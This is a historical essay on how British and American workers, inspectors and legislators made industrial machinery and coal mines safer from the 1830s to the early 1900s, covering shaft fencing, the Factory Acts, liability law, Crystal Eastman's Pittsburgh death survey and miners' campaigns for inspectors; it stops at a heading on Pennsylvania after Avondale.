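# What Labor Movements Achieved in Making Dangerous Industrial Machinery Safer

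## What made factories and mines so dangerous, and who bore the cost?

From the 1830s on, workers in Britain and the United States campaigned to make industrial machinery and mines less dangerous. They wanted fencing (the British word for covers or enclosures around moving machine parts), state inspectors with the power to enter mills and pits, payment for the injured, and some say in how dangerous work was done. They did much of this campaigning through trade unions, associations of workers that bargain with employers on their members' behalf. A union's main means of pressing a demand is the strike, in which members stop work together. Successful bargaining usually produces a collective agreement, a binding contract between a union and one or more employers that sets pay, hours and sometimes safety rules.

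For much of the nineteenth century, workers took a legal risk by forming unions or striking. In Britain, the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it an offence for workers to combine for higher wages or shorter hours. Parliament repealed them in 1824, but an act of 1825 left strikers open to prosecution for "molesting" or "obstructing" others, and British unions had no secure legal standing until the 1870s. American prosecutors charged workers with the common-law crime of conspiracy, and a Philadelphia jury convicted a group of striking shoemakers of it in 1806. In *Commonwealth v. Hunt* (1842), the highest court of Massachusetts ruled that forming a union was not in itself a crime. Later in the century, though, American judges broke many strikes by issuing injunctions, which are court orders to stop.

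### Shafts, belts and gears

A nineteenth-century mill drove its many machines from one large water wheel or steam engine. The wheel or engine turned a long line shaft, which usually hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the room. Belts (British millhands called them straps) ran from pulleys on the shaft down to the machines, and gears passed the motion from one shaft to another. A worker could disconnect one machine by shifting its belt onto a loose pulley, but the shaft overhead kept turning as long as the wheel or engine ran.

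A bare rotating shaft could kill a worker by catching a sleeve, an apron or a strand of hair and winding it up, dragging the wearer in at a hundred or more turns a minute. *Ground in the Mill*, an 1854 article in *Household Words*, a weekly magazine edited by Charles Dickens, collected cases from British factories. One man climbed up to put a strap back on its drum, and the shaft caught his smock and tore off both his arms. A boy was brushing dust from a ceiling with a cloth over his head when the shaft caught the cloth. Many of the victims were oiling, whitewashing or mending a belt, jobs that took them up among the shafts while the engine ran. The article was campaigning journalism, with cases chosen to horrify, but it also gave a three-year toll of 106 deaths, 142 hands or arms, and 1,287 fingers.

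American factories had the same hazard fifty years later. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations* describes a boy in a coffin plant who was killed by shafting that turned 300 times a minute. *How factories were made safe*, an essay on the history of industrial safety, cites the historian Mark Aldrich's estimate that between 1869 and 1927 the American injury rate rose by up to 3 percent with each additional horsepower per worker.

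### Underground

Coal miners faced other dangers, including falling slate. Crystal Eastman's *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910) describes the mines around Pittsburgh, where a miner and a helper worked in a "room" cut into the seam. A machine sawed a slot under the coal, the miner blasted down the coal above it, and the two men shovelled it into small cars. Blasting also loosened the slate overhead. The miner held it up with timber posts set about every seven feet, and state law required him to test the roof and take down dangerous slate before he dug. But mines paid by the ton, and setting a post took fifteen or twenty minutes, so a man with a nearly full car at the end of the day had a reason to put it off. Sometimes he had no posts to set. One old Scottish miner recalled that when he asked for some, his boss said he could go and cut them himself.

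Mules, ropes or electric motors then hauled the cars out through passages so narrow that a train could crush a man against the wall. Pennsylvania law required shelter holes along these passages, but a mine with motor haulage was exempt from the stricter spacing requirement if it gave its men a separate walkway. Eastman visited a mine where this walkway was unlit, littered with slate and at most five and a half feet high, so the miners walked along the track instead.

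Gas explosions could kill hundreds of miners at once. Methane, which miners called firedamp, seeps out of coal and ignites at a flame or spark, and the blast can set off coal dust in the air. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration estimates that 3,242 people died in American coal mining in 1907, the deadliest year on record. It estimates that 358 of them died in one explosion near Monongah, West Virginia. That explosion was the worst in the country's history, but it accounted for only about one in nine of the year's deaths. Roof falls were less dramatic but more constant. A table printed by the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, lists at least 859 deaths from roof falls in American coal mines in the first eleven months of 1920.

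Between 1902 and 1906, 3.39 of every thousand American coal miners died at work each year, compared with 1.28 in Britain and 1.00 in Belgium, according to figures Eastman took from the US Geological Survey. She also quoted the view that no country had better natural conditions for mining coal safely than the United States, which suggests that geology does not explain the higher American death rate.

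### One county, one year

Eastman, a lawyer, did this work for the Pittsburgh Survey, a study of working and living conditions that the Russell Sage Foundation sponsored. Her team copied the coroner's records of every industrial death in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from July 1906 to June 1907. They then looked for the families, talked to fellow workmen and asked the employers for their records, which they saw in only a third of cases. The CDC, the US public health agency, calls her study the earliest systematic survey of workplace deaths in the twentieth-century United States.

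They found 526 deaths. Set against Eastman's round figures for the size of each workforce, the deaths give these rough rates:

| Work | Workers | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills | 70,000 | 195 | 2.8 |
| Railroads | 50,000 | 125 | 2.5 |
| Coal mines | 20,000 | 71 | 3.6 |
| All other work | 110,000 | 135 | 1.2 |
| Total | 250,000 | 526 | 2.1 |

These rates may be somewhat high because they come from a boom year. If they held over a forty-year working life, about one worker in twelve would die on the job. Of the workers who died, 58 percent were thirty or under.

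Explosions killed fewer workers than more ordinary accidents did. The county had no mine explosion that year. Of the 71 miners killed, 48 died in roof falls, nine were killed by trains, and six died from electric shock. In the steel mills, explosions of hot metal killed 22 men, while cranes killed 42 and falls killed 24. Repair men often died because somebody started a machine without knowing that they were inside it or on top of it. Many such deaths on the cranes would have been prevented by a removable plug in the electrical circuit that the repair man could keep in his pocket. A superintendent told Eastman that the cranes kept running during repairs because each stage of the mill depended on the one before it, and because everyone with the authority to stop them had an income that depended on output.

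Employers at the time commonly blamed about 95 percent of accidents on workers' carelessness, but Eastman disagreed. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's summary of her figures, employers alone were at fault in 113 of the 377 deaths for which she could judge responsibility, and the victim or his workmates were even partly to blame in at most 44 percent. Of the 132 deaths she traced to the victim, 47 involved men who were very young, new to the work or physically impaired. Her death count is much more reliable than these figures on blame, which are the least reliable in her book. They rest largely on inquest testimony, often from foremen with something to hide, and Eastman admitted that she had no engineering training.

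### Why so few were paid

An injured worker could take what the employer offered or sue for negligence. To win, he had to prove that the employer had failed to use ordinary care, and Pennsylvania judges measured ordinary care by what other employers usually did. Even breaking a safety law was not enough to prove negligence. In 1894 a man fell to his death through open joists that an 1893 statute required the builder to cover. His widow lost because she alleged no negligence beyond the breach of the statute.

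If the worker did prove negligence, the employer still had three common-law defenses, which were rules judges had made in deciding cases. The best known goes back to an English case, *Priestley v. Fowler* (1837). A butcher's servant was injured when the van he was riding on broke down. His master had sent him out on it with goods, another servant was driving, and a fellow servant had overloaded it. The judge, Lord Abinger, refused him damages, partly because he was free to decline the trip and probably knew the danger as well as his master did. Abinger also feared that allowing such claims would make masters liable for too much. A master might, for example, have to compensate his footman for harm caused by a drunken coachman.

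Lawyers came to treat *Priestley v. Fowler* as the source of the fellow-servant rule, under which an employer was not liable for a worker's injury if another employee had caused it. Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, argues that this is a misreading. He sees *Priestley* as a failed attempt to establish that masters owed their servants a duty of care, and traces the rule to a later case, *Hutchinson v. York*. American judges adopted the rule quickly. Eastman illustrated its effect with an example in which a careless yard master puts a car of dynamite in the wrong place on a train. It explodes miles away and kills a station agent and a cow. The farmer can recover the price of the cow from the railroad, but the agent's widow gets nothing because her husband and the yard master worked for the same company.

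The legal defense of assumption of risk barred an injured worker from compensation if he had stayed on the job when he knew, or should have known, about the danger. It therefore protected employers most when a defect was obvious. A seventeen-year-old laundry worker in Pennsylvania told her foreman that a loose board in front of the rolls was in her way. He did nothing, the board flew up, and the rolls crushed her hands. She lost her case because she had kept working beside a board she should have known was dangerous. A worker who complained of a danger could avoid this defense for a while, but only if he was promised a repair.

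Under the rule of contributory negligence, people whose own carelessness had helped cause their injuries could recover no damages, however careless the other side had been. The rule predated the factory cases. In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), an English court refused damages to a man who had ridden hard into a pole the defendant had left across a road. In a mill, the same reasoning could defeat the claim of a worker who had reached too close to an unguarded wheel.

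Lemuel Shaw, the Massachusetts chief justice who wrote the opinion in *Commonwealth v. Hunt*, established the fellow-servant rule in American law that same year. He ruled against a railroad engineer injured by a switchman's mistake, reasoning that workers accept the risks of a job when they take it and that higher wages presumably compensate them. The evidence partly supports him, since the economic historian Price Fishback reports that dangerous jobs did pay somewhat more. But workers had few chances to buy accident insurance with the extra money, and a man injured early in his career had not had time to save. A dissenting judge in South Carolina had argued in 1841 that railroads would take more care if they bore more liability.

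Most cases never reached a verdict. Fishback finds from state commissions' samples that about half the families of men killed at work received something, on average about a year's income. Eastman's figures are bleaker. Of 235 widows and families of married men, 59 got nothing and another 65 got $100 or less, roughly the price of a funeral. Employers paid the hospital bill in 84 percent of the injury cases, but none of eleven men who lost an eye received more than $200. After an overloaded floor collapsed on her husband, one widow with four children turned down $400 and sued for $20,000. She begged at a church door while she waited for the trial, where the judge directed the jury to find for the company. Families, neighbors and workmates bore most of the cost, and very little of it reached public funds or organized charity. Workers' compensation, a no-fault system of fixed payments, replaced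 these rules in most American industries, mainly in the 1910s.

### Counting deaths and counting injuries

Danger is usually measured by the number of injuries or deaths in a group of workers over a year, as Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. Injuries are far more numerous than deaths, but their total depends on which ones people record. *Fencing with Humanity*, a follow-up article in *Household Words*, cited a half-year total of more than 2,000 accidents from the British factory inspectors. About six in ten were cuts, tears and bruises that the magazine called not dangerous. A mill that stopped recording cuts would have looked far safer without any change in its machinery. Eastman declined to estimate a yearly total of injuries because a count that combines scratched fingers with lost legs is not useful.

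Comparisons between workplaces suffer from reporting bias because some workplaces record a larger share of their injuries than others. Suppose two mills each have forty injuries in a year. In one, a union makes sure that members report their injuries and nobody fears dismissal for it, so the mill records thirty-five. In the other, the men keep quiet about most of their injuries, and the mill records fifteen. The union mill then appears more than twice as dangerous. A new law can distort comparisons over time in the same way if it gives workers a reason to report injuries that they used to ignore.

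Deaths are much harder to leave out of the records than injuries, because there is a body and usually an inquest, and the definition of a death doesn't vary from mill to mill. But official death counts could still be badly wrong. Pennsylvania's factory inspector recorded 295 fatal accidents in the whole state for 1907, while Eastman, using the coroner's files, found 260 in the industrial establishments of one county over a twelve-month period, half of which fell in 1907. Deaths are also rare enough that a single mill's record is mostly a matter of chance, and death counts omit disabling injuries such as the loss of both arms. The best evidence of whether a law or a union made work safer is usually a death rate across many workplaces and several years, taken from a source that employers do not control.

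It matters whether workers' action reduced the harm or only changed the law, because laws were easier to get than safety. Pennsylvania's factory act already required owners to guard their belts, shafts, saws and gears. In the year Eastman studied, belts caught and killed eleven men in Allegheny County, and she wrote that anyone who walked through the mills with open eyes knew the state did not enforce the act. A law that a union helped to pass is thus weak evidence that the union saved anyone. Deaths might have fallen without the union, as engineers redesigned machines, managers took an interest in safety and accidents became more expensive.

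## How did British workers get factory machinery fenced?

British textile workers got a fencing law in 1844, during a long campaign for a ten-hour working day. Government inspectors did more than the workers to put fencing into the law, and in 1856 mill owners persuaded Parliament to cut back the fencing requirement.

### Why hours came first

Organized workers had little to do with the first factory law, the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802. Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and the father of the later prime minister, introduced it to protect pauper children whom poorhouses had sent to the cotton mills. It limited their day to twelve hours, banned night work and allowed no more than two children to a bed. Magistrates chose local "visitors" to enforce it, but the visitors achieved little. *Two steps forward, one step back*, a history of British safety law by Eves, a former inspector,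 explains that many of the magistrates owned mills and some visitors were clergymen with mill owners among their parishioners. Parliament passed further acts in 1819, 1825 and 1831 without solving this problem.

Workers in the textile towns of Yorkshire and Lancashire formed short-time committees, local groups that held meetings and petitioned for a shorter working day. Most members could not vote, even after the Reform Act of 1832, so they needed allies with access to Parliament and found several among the Tories. Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land steward, compared child labor in the mills to slavery in an 1830 newspaper letter and then worked with the committees. Michael Sadler introduced a ten-hours bill in the Commons and chaired an inquiry that heard mill workers describe their conditions. Sadler failed to win a seat in the 1832 election, and Lord Ashley, an evangelical aristocrat, took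 over the bill. John Fielden, a cotton mill owner and a radical rather than a Tory, got the Ten Hours Act through Parliament in 1847.

The campaigners talked mostly about children, and later about women. The children's treatment was bad enough to justify this focus, but it was also tactical. Most members of Parliament refused to limit men's hours because they believed a grown man was free to make his own bargain with an employer. But a mill could not easily run without its women and children. Children pieced together broken threads for the adult spinners, for example, so a law that sent the children home after ten hours would usually send the men home too.

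J. M. Cobbett, an MP who worked with the committees, admitted this aim in 1853. He proposed that every mill should stop its engine from 5:30 p.m. to 6 a.m., which would have limited everyone's hours at once. "The man in the factory is not free," he told the Commons. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) reports that he had to withdraw the bill. When he tried again in 1855, the House refused by eight votes to let him introduce it.

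The government answered the ten-hours bills with the Factory Act of 1833. It barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and those under eighteen to twelve. This was a poor result for the committees, because owners could work the children in relays and keep the adults at their machines for as long as before. The act also created an inspectorate, though according to The Peel Web, a website on British political history, manufacturers suggested this. Owners who already kept shorter hours had good reason to want officials to hold their competitors to the same limits.

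### Four inspectors

The inspectorate began with four men for the whole United Kingdom, each paid £1,000 a year. A member of the short-time committee in Birstall, Yorkshire, dismissed them as a failed lawyer, a ruined merchant, a poor aristocrat and somebody's friend. The friend was Leonard Horner, a geologist whose family manufactured linen. He became the most determined of the four, and his main district was Lancashire.

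The inspectors could enter mills, question workers and make regulations. The *Factories Act 1833* allowed them to jail people for two months for not paying a fine. At first they prosecuted often. Horner took over in Lancashire in 1836 and within five weeks had inspected 596 mills and begun prosecuting 114 owners, according to *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020). In 1838 the inspectors brought 868 cases against 397 employers, or about one employer for every eight mills on their original list. None of these cases was about fencing, because no law yet required it.

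The fines were too small to change much. In 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths of Bolton, a firm known for treating its workers well, for several offences, including employing children without proof of their age. The owners sat beside the magistrates, who convicted the firm on three counts and fined it the minimum of 60 shillings, plus 51 shillings in costs. Cawood points out that it was cheaper to pay such fines and keep employing the children. Horner prosecuted the Ashworths again in 1840, using a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates acquitted the firm because it had not been "wilfully or grossly negligent," and fined the child's father 20 shillings instead. In 1849 Horner complained that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions.

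Historians disagree about why the inspectors did not prosecute more. The sociologist W. G. Carson argued that so many respectable employers broke the law that officials could not treat the offences as real crimes. Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn replied that the inspectors had too few staff and too little legal backing to prosecute more. The Bolton cases fit either account, but the inspectors were certainly short of staff. At the end of 1836 Horner had five deputies and had to discipline two of them for refusing to follow his instructions.

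Workers made up for some of this. In 1849 one of Horner's deputies visited a mill at Earby in Yorkshire and found nothing wrong. That night a worker sent an anonymous tip, and the deputy went back and found under-age children hidden in the latrines. Cawood credits tip-offs for many of Horner's most spectacular prosecutions. Horner made a point of meeting the short-time committees, although the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, had warned the inspectors in 1844 that contact with them would harm the public service. Other workers resented the inspectors because families needed their children's wages.

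### How fencing got into the 1844 Act

Graham nonetheless relied on Horner, who drafted the Factory Act of 1844. It was the first British law to require fencing, and it applied to nearly all textile mills. The act distinguished mill gearing (the shafts and wheels that carried power from the engine) from the manufacturing machines it drove. Owners had to fence every part of the mill gearing securely. They also had to fence flywheels, waterwheels and hoists if children or young people were likely to pass or work near them. No child, young person or woman could clean the gearing while it was driving the machines, or work between the fixed and moving parts of a self-acting machine such as a spinning mule.

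The act also required owners to report to a surgeon any injury that kept someone from returning to work by nine o'clock the next morning. The surgeon investigated the cause and informed the inspector. The Home Secretary could then authorize the inspector to sue for damages on the injured person's behalf, and Eves reports that inspectors won many such suits. A mill hand who faced the common-law defenses alone had a much worse chance of winning. An inspector could also give an owner written notice that a manufacturing machine was dangerous. The owner could take the dispute to arbitration, and even if he lost, he faced no penalty for leaving the machine unfenced unless it injured somebody.

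The short-time committees had helped win the 1833 Act, without which there would have been no inspectors to press for fences. But the committees wanted a ten-hour day, and the 1844 act only gave women the same twelve-hour limit as young people. They won the shorter day in 1847, when Fielden's Ten Hours Act limited women and young people to ten hours. Owners evaded it by moving these workers in and out of the mill in relays so complicated that an inspector could not work out how long anyone had worked. An act of 1850 ended most of this by fixing the start and end of the working day, but it raised the limit to ten and a half hours on weekdays.

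Even then, some owners ran the engine for a few extra minutes at the start and end of the day and around meals. The inspectors called this "nibbling" and estimated it could gain an owner a month's work a year. Horner complained that these mills posted a lookout, who signalled to stop the engine when an inspector came into view.

### The dispute over high shafts

For nine years the inspectors did not fully enforce the fencing rule on shafts. Owners maintained that a horizontal shaft more than seven feet above the floor was safe because nobody could reach it, but workers had to climb up to these shafts for jobs such as oiling. Eves reports 128 serious shaft accidents in the three years before 1854, 35 of them fatal. That is about a third of the 106 factory deaths that *Ground in the Mill* counted over roughly the same period.

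Lord Palmerston, then Home Secretary, told the inspectors that their failure to enforce the law had caused many of these accidents. In January 1854 the inspectors announced that they would require owners to fence every shaft, however high. In March a deputation of owners visited Palmerston, and he suspended the order. He let them protect the high shafts by other means of their choosing, but Hutchins and Harrison found that the owners did not take the necessary precautions and that the number of accidents did not fall. In January 1855 the Home Office told the inspectors to enforce the law after all, and to prosecute without waiting for somebody to get hurt.

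The mill owners met in Manchester that March and formed an association, which soon became the National Association of Factory Occupiers. Members paid a shilling per horsepower, or £5 for a mill with a hundred-horsepower engine. The association planned to pay the fines of members whom the inspectors prosecuted, which would have removed most of the deterrent. *Fencing with Humanity* said that the existing penalties priced a worker's life at £20.

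The owners had some technical arguments. William Fairbairn, a leading engineer, had reported in 1853 that fencing high shafts was neither practical nor safe. A speaker at the Manchester meeting warned that cotton dust would collect inside miles of wooden casing, catch fire from a spark and burn down the mill. Thomas Howell, one of the inspectors, checked this at a large factory in Hyde, near Manchester. He had the manager take down a length of casing that had been up for more than six months and found no dust or cotton inside. Howell checked only one factory, but this was better evidence than the speaker had offered.

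The cost of fencing was modest too. John Kincaid, the inspector for Scotland, reported that one factory had enclosed 350 feet of shafting for £6 and another had enclosed 324 feet for a little over £16. At those prices, a mile of casing would have cost about £90 to £260.

Many owners were angrier about the inspectors themselves. At a meeting in Halifax, a Mr. Whitworth complained that they searched mills "as if the proprietors were the greatest scum of the earth." He wanted to repeal or completely remake the Factory Act. The association's rules forbade it to try to change the legal hours or abolish inspection, but Hutchins and Harrison thought its real aim was to repeal the Factory Acts, and so did the short-time committees. In February 1856 the *Halifax Guardian* warned that "the ten hours men must prepare for another campaign," because the fencing dispute could be as fatal to the Factory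 Act as relays had been to the ten-hour limit. The committees were thus worried about fencing at least partly because they feared longer hours.

### Dickens and Martineau

The best-known defenders of fencing were journalists. Dickens's magazine nicknamed the owners' group the "Association for the Mangling of Operatives" and ran a series of articles against it. Henry Morley, one of Dickens's regular assistants, wrote the articles, according to *Hard Times and the Factory Controversy* (Fielding and Smith, 1970). Fielding and Smith also found that Dickens originally meant to include one of Morley's cases, a girl whose arm had been torn off by a machine, in *Hard Times*, the novel he was writing in 1854.

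Harriet Martineau, a popular writer on economics who had contributed to the same magazine, took the owners' side. She wrote a pamphlet against "meddling legislation" and offered it to the association, which paid her a hundred guineas and published it. Martineau argued that enclosing machinery to a height of seven feet was enough, and that any worker who climbed higher was responsible for his own safety, even if his job took him there. This is close to the reasoning behind assumption of risk and has the same weakness, because a man whose foreman sent him up to whitewash a ceiling had not really chosen the danger.

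Her objection to the numbers was stronger. *Household Words* had written that shafts would "mangle or murder" two thousand people every year. The inspectors counted a little over forty people a year killed or maimed by unfenced shafts. The magazine's reply, *Our Wicked Mis-statements*, described the dispute as a strike of Lancashire masters against the law. Morley's side also explained that "unfenced shafts" had been shorthand for the owners' resistance to fencing in general. That was a weak defense of a bad figure, although forty deaths and maimings a year were reason enough to enclose the shafts.

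### The reversal of 1856

In early 1856 the inspectors won a case in the Court of Queen's Bench, one of the country's senior courts, after two magistrates had reached opposite decisions on the same point. Lord Campbell ruled that owners had to obey the fencing law strictly.

The association then went to Parliament. In April Colonel Wilson Patten, a Lancashire MP, introduced a bill to change the fencing rules, and it passed over the opposition of Cobbett and others. The new act required mill owners to securely fence only those parts of the mill gearing that women, young people and children were likely to touch in their ordinary work. If an owner objected to fencing anything else, the dispute could go to an arbitrator skilled in building that kind of machinery. Horner protested that engineers knew how machines worked but had little idea how people got caught in them. Engineers also depended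 on mill owners for business. The inspectors decided not to issue notices that could lead to arbitration, so in practice they stopped trying to get the high shafts fenced.

On fencing, campaigning for women and children worked against adult men. Limiting hours for some workers had usually limited them for everyone, but a fence around the gearing that a girl passed every day did not protect the man who climbed up to oil a shaft near the ceiling. The inspectors noted in January 1857 that Parliament had kept the protection for people who worked near the gearing every day and knew its dangers, but had removed it for those sent up on special jobs, who often did not know them. According to Eves, this setback was corrected in 1891, thirty-five years later.

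The owners got nothing else they wanted. They had asked the Home Secretary, now Sir George Grey, to remove Horner from office, but Grey only reprimanded him. The ten-hours law also survived. By 1861 the president of the economic section of the British Association, a scientific society, was praising its results as something all parties could be proud of. Hutchins and Harrison credit the inspectors' reports for much of this change in opinion. The textile trade had also prospered, which made it hard to argue that the Factory Acts would ruin it.

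### Inspectors from the shop floor

Parliament extended the factory acts to other industries in the 1860s. In 1867 it added most manufacturing premises with fifty or more workers and left smaller workshops to local authorities, many of which did nothing. The factory inspectors took over the workshops in 1871, when the whole service had only 35 inspectors and sub-inspectors. The Factory and Workshop Act of 1878 then combined the existing laws and covered almost all of manufacturing. It banned children from cleaning any machinery in motion, but owners still did not have to fence mill gearing if its position or construction made it as safe as if it were fenced. Inspectors and owners argued about which gearing met that test until well into the twentieth century.

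By this time unions had a national body, the Trades Union Congress, and they argued that the laws were failing because there were too few inspectors. They also argued that more inspectors should be people who had done factory work. Officials had long thought the opposite, and Cawood quotes an 1856 civil service report that people already familiar with the factory system had "made the worst sub-inspectors." The unions had a good point, since a former spinner would know where under-age children were hiding and which guards came off when the inspector left. The government gave way slowly. In the early 1880s it made J. D. Prior, secretary of the carpenters' union, an inspector, and in 1893 it created a junior grade of inspectors' assistants for working men.

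Women's organizations, including the Women's Protective and Provident League, which organized women into unions, ran a similar campaign for women inspectors. Alexander Redgrave, the first chief inspector, had written in 1879 that the job was incompatible with the "gentle and home-loving character of a woman," but in 1893 the government appointed the first two women, May Abraham and Mary Paterson. There were thirty by 1921, according to *Women in the Factory*, a history of their branch. They dealt with machinery, but much of their work was on poisoning, ventilation and working hours.

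The act of 1891 let the Home Secretary certify a process as dangerous and make special rules for it, and 22 sets of rules followed, most of them on dangers to health. The act of 1901 combined the laws again. It placed fencing in section 10, after nine sections on matters such as drains, ventilation and overcrowding, according to the contents of Bowstead's legal manual (1901).

### Did the factories become safer?

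It is hard to measure how the safety laws affected accidents. Bartrip (1983), in *State Intervention in Mid-Nineteenth Century Britain*, argues that accident statistics cannot isolate the laws' effect because technology, medicine and attitudes to human life were changing at the same time. The reporting rules also changed. In 1844 an accident counted if the worker could not return by nine the next morning. From 1867 an ironworks had to report an injury only if it kept the worker away for 48 hours, and the 1891 Act changed the test again. Death counts are also difficult to compare because the law kept spreading to more dangerous industries. Hansard's *HC Deb 28 July 1914 vol 65 c1136W* (1914), a written parliamentary answer, gives 946 deaths in factories and workshops in 1909, which the Home Secretary warned had been an unusually slack year for trade, and 1,309 in 1913. These figures include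 places such as shipyards that the 1844 Act never covered, so comparing them with the roughly 35 deaths a year in the mills of the early 1850s would mean very little.

Fences must have saved some people, but there is no good estimate of how many, and the inspectors failed to get the high shafts enclosed. The shorter day may have prevented as many accidents as the fencing law did in its first decades. Between 1833 and 1850, the legal limit for young people in textile mills fell from 69 hours a week to 60. If the danger in each hour stayed the same, the shorter week alone would have cut their accidents by about 13 percent. The real reduction could have been smaller, because owners had a reason to run their machines faster to make up for lost time, or larger, because less tired workers make fewer mistakes.

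The movement's gains in safety were therefore less certain than its gains in hours and depended more on other people. Workers had organized for decades around the ten-hour day, and owners who attacked it in 1855 had to deny that they were doing so. No comparable movement campaigned for fencing shafts, which depended on a few inspectors, some sympathetic MPs and a magazine. Enforcement later became stronger where workers were well organized. The socialist Sidney Webb, in a 1910 preface to Hutchins and Harrison's book, wrote that either the factory inspector or union and employers' association officials, acting together, enforced the rules in cotton spinning. In London's shirt and blouse trades, where unions were weak, he found hardly any effective rules.

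## How did miners win safety laws and inspectors?

British coal miners campaigned directly for safety inspectors, whereas textile workers had not campaigned directly for machine fencing. The miners also won the right to have their own official at the pit. American miners won their first inspectors in 1869. They won their strongest law a century later, after a strike that their union's leaders had not called.

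### Inspectors who could only advise

Miners had little part in the first British mining law. Lord Ashley, who had led the ten-hours bills in Parliament, introduced it after an official report described women and children working underground, some of them nearly naked. The Mines and Collieries Act of 1842 barred women, girls and boys under ten from working below ground. Nearly three-quarters of the petitions to Parliament opposed regulating child labor, according to Spartacus Educational's *Mines and Collieries Act*, and most came from districts that depended on it. The act did nothing about explosions or roof falls. Its single inspector reported on social conditions and had instructions not to go down the mines, according to Boyd's 1879 history, *Coal Mines Inspection*.

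Miners began asking for more in November 1846, when a large meeting at Dudley, held after a colliery explosion, petitioned the government for underground inspectors. In May 1847 the Miners' Association of Great Britain, a union with members in all the mining districts, sent Parliament a fuller petition. The union wanted no mine to operate until an inspector had approved its ventilation and safety precautions and licensed it. It also asked that some inspectors have practical knowledge of colliery work, and that anyone who disobeyed an inspector's order pay at least £100 into a fund for the families of men killed in the mines.

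Thomas Duncombe, an MP who worked with the union, introduced bills based on these demands in 1847 and 1849. The second would have sent an inspector to every colliery four times a year with the power to order changes. Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, objected that owners were responsible for safety and should not be able to pass any of that responsibility to the government. This was a reasonable worry, since an owner whose mine blew up could have pointed to the inspector's approval. His objection also suited owners who did not want officials telling them how to run their pits.

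In January 1849 an explosion killed 75 people at the Darley Main colliery in Yorkshire, where the man in charge of ventilation could hardly read and could not write. More petitions followed, and two official inquiries recommended inspection. The Coal Mines Inspection Act of 1850 provided for inspectors but did not give them the powers the miners had asked for. The first four inspectors could enter any colliery and point out dangers to the manager. If he did nothing, they could only report him to the Home Secretary. In 1852 the owners of the Cymmer colliery in South Wales ignored an inspector's warning about ventilation, and in 1856 an explosion there killed 114 people.

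### The checkweighman

Owners had the most influence over the next act, in 1855. It set seven general rules for all collieries and let each colliery add special rules. The general rules came largely from a conference of 49 owners' representatives, six inspectors and four workmen's delegates. An owner who broke the rules faced a fine of up to £5, plus £1 for each further day, while a miner could go to jail for three months. Some owners proposed special rules to punish men who missed church or came to work on Monday unshaven.

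The miners organized better for the act of 1860. Wages were high, so they could afford local associations and delegates in London, and more than 30,000 of them signed petitions. One of their main demands was about pay. Hewers, who cut the coal, earned a set price for each tub they filled or for a quantity that the owner's staff measured. One witness later told a parliamentary committee that tubs which held five hundredweight when new held six or seven after repairs. A hewer filling the repaired tubs could be cutting 20 to 40 percent more coal for the same money.

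The House of Commons accepted a clause that let the miners appoint a checkweighman, at their own expense, to stand at the pit top and check the coal weights that the owner's clerk recorded. The Lords struck the clause out, then put it back after what Boyd calls the "clamour" of the miners' delegates.

The new checkweighman was not yet very independent, because the men had to choose him from those already employed at the mine, where the owner could dismiss him. Many owners also kept measuring coal instead of weighing it. In 1869 the owners' association asked for the power to remove a checkweighman whenever an owner wished, but the government's next bill would have required the owner to show a magistrate good cause. The Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1872 then required nearly all mines to pay by weight.

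The *Coal Mines Regulation Act, 1887* (Irish Statute Book) made the checkweighman's job much more secure. If a majority elected him by ballot, he could recover a share of his wages from every man whom the mine paid by weight, including men hired after the election. An owner therefore could not cut off his pay by replacing the miners who had voted for him.

The checkweighman's official job concerned pay, but he also helped improve safety indirectly. He was at the pit every day, knew the men, could keep accounts and did not depend on the manager for his wages. He could therefore take a complaint about gas or bad timber to the manager or the inspector when a hewer might fear losing his job for doing so. Many checkweighmen also became officers of their local unions.

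### Two shafts, and a right few men used

In January 1862 the cast-iron beam of a pumping engine broke at the Hartley colliery in Northumberland. About twenty tons of iron fell down the mine's only shaft and blocked it. Rescuers dug for days, but all 204 men trapped below suffocated. Parliament passed an act that year requiring every colliery to have at least two ways out, though it gave existing mines time to comply.

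The cause of the deaths and the remedy were both obvious, and the miners did not have to fight for the law requiring two shafts. A government commissioner had recommended two shafts as early as 1850. After the Hartley disaster, every mine inspector supported the idea, as did most owners and managers in Durham, and nobody in Parliament opposed it.

Other dangers, such as gas explosions, were harder to agree on. In December 1866 explosions at the Oaks colliery in Yorkshire killed 361 people, including 27 rescuers. The pit had a good reputation for ventilation, and the inquest jury could not say what had lit the gas. Miners had formed a national association at a conference in Leeds in 1863, and they kept up petitions, mass meetings and visits to ministers while bills failed in 1869, 1870 and 1871. The act of 1872 met several of their demands, including payment by weight and a certificate of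 competence for every mine manager. Owners had resisted the certificate requirement because it limited their choice of manager, although some managers and overmen could not read.

The 1872 act also let the men at each mine appoint two coworkers to inspect it at the men's own expense. This was the only clause in the bill that the miners opposed, though it later became one of the most admired parts of the law. They argued that a man who reported badly on a mine would risk losing his job there, and they wanted more government inspectors instead. Their concern was justified, because miners rarely used the right in its first year. The 1887 act let them appoint practical miners from outside the mine, whom its manager could not dismiss.

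Miners elsewhere copied the idea. New South Wales gave its miners elected "check inspectors" in 1876, according to the Mining and Energy Union's *Guardians of Mine Safety*, and coal miners there and in Queensland still elect safety representatives. *Voice and resistance* (2023), a study of miners in Australia and New Zealand, points out that most other workers waited another century for similar rights.

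The British laws did not quickly reduce the number of deaths. Colliery accidents killed 1,017 people in 1854 and 1,075 in 1871. The industry grew a great deal in between, so the risk to each miner fell, but better engineering may explain as much of this as the inspectors do. Boyd gives a more specific comparison, from evidence by the colliery owner George Elliot. Roof falls killed 1.3 men for every half-million tons of coal in the north of England, where the owners put up the timber props, and 3.2 in South Wales, where they left it to the men. The rock also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits what the miners argued in 1873, when some owners tried to write special rules making the men responsible for propping. In Scotland the dispute nearly caused a strike.

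### Pennsylvania after Avondale

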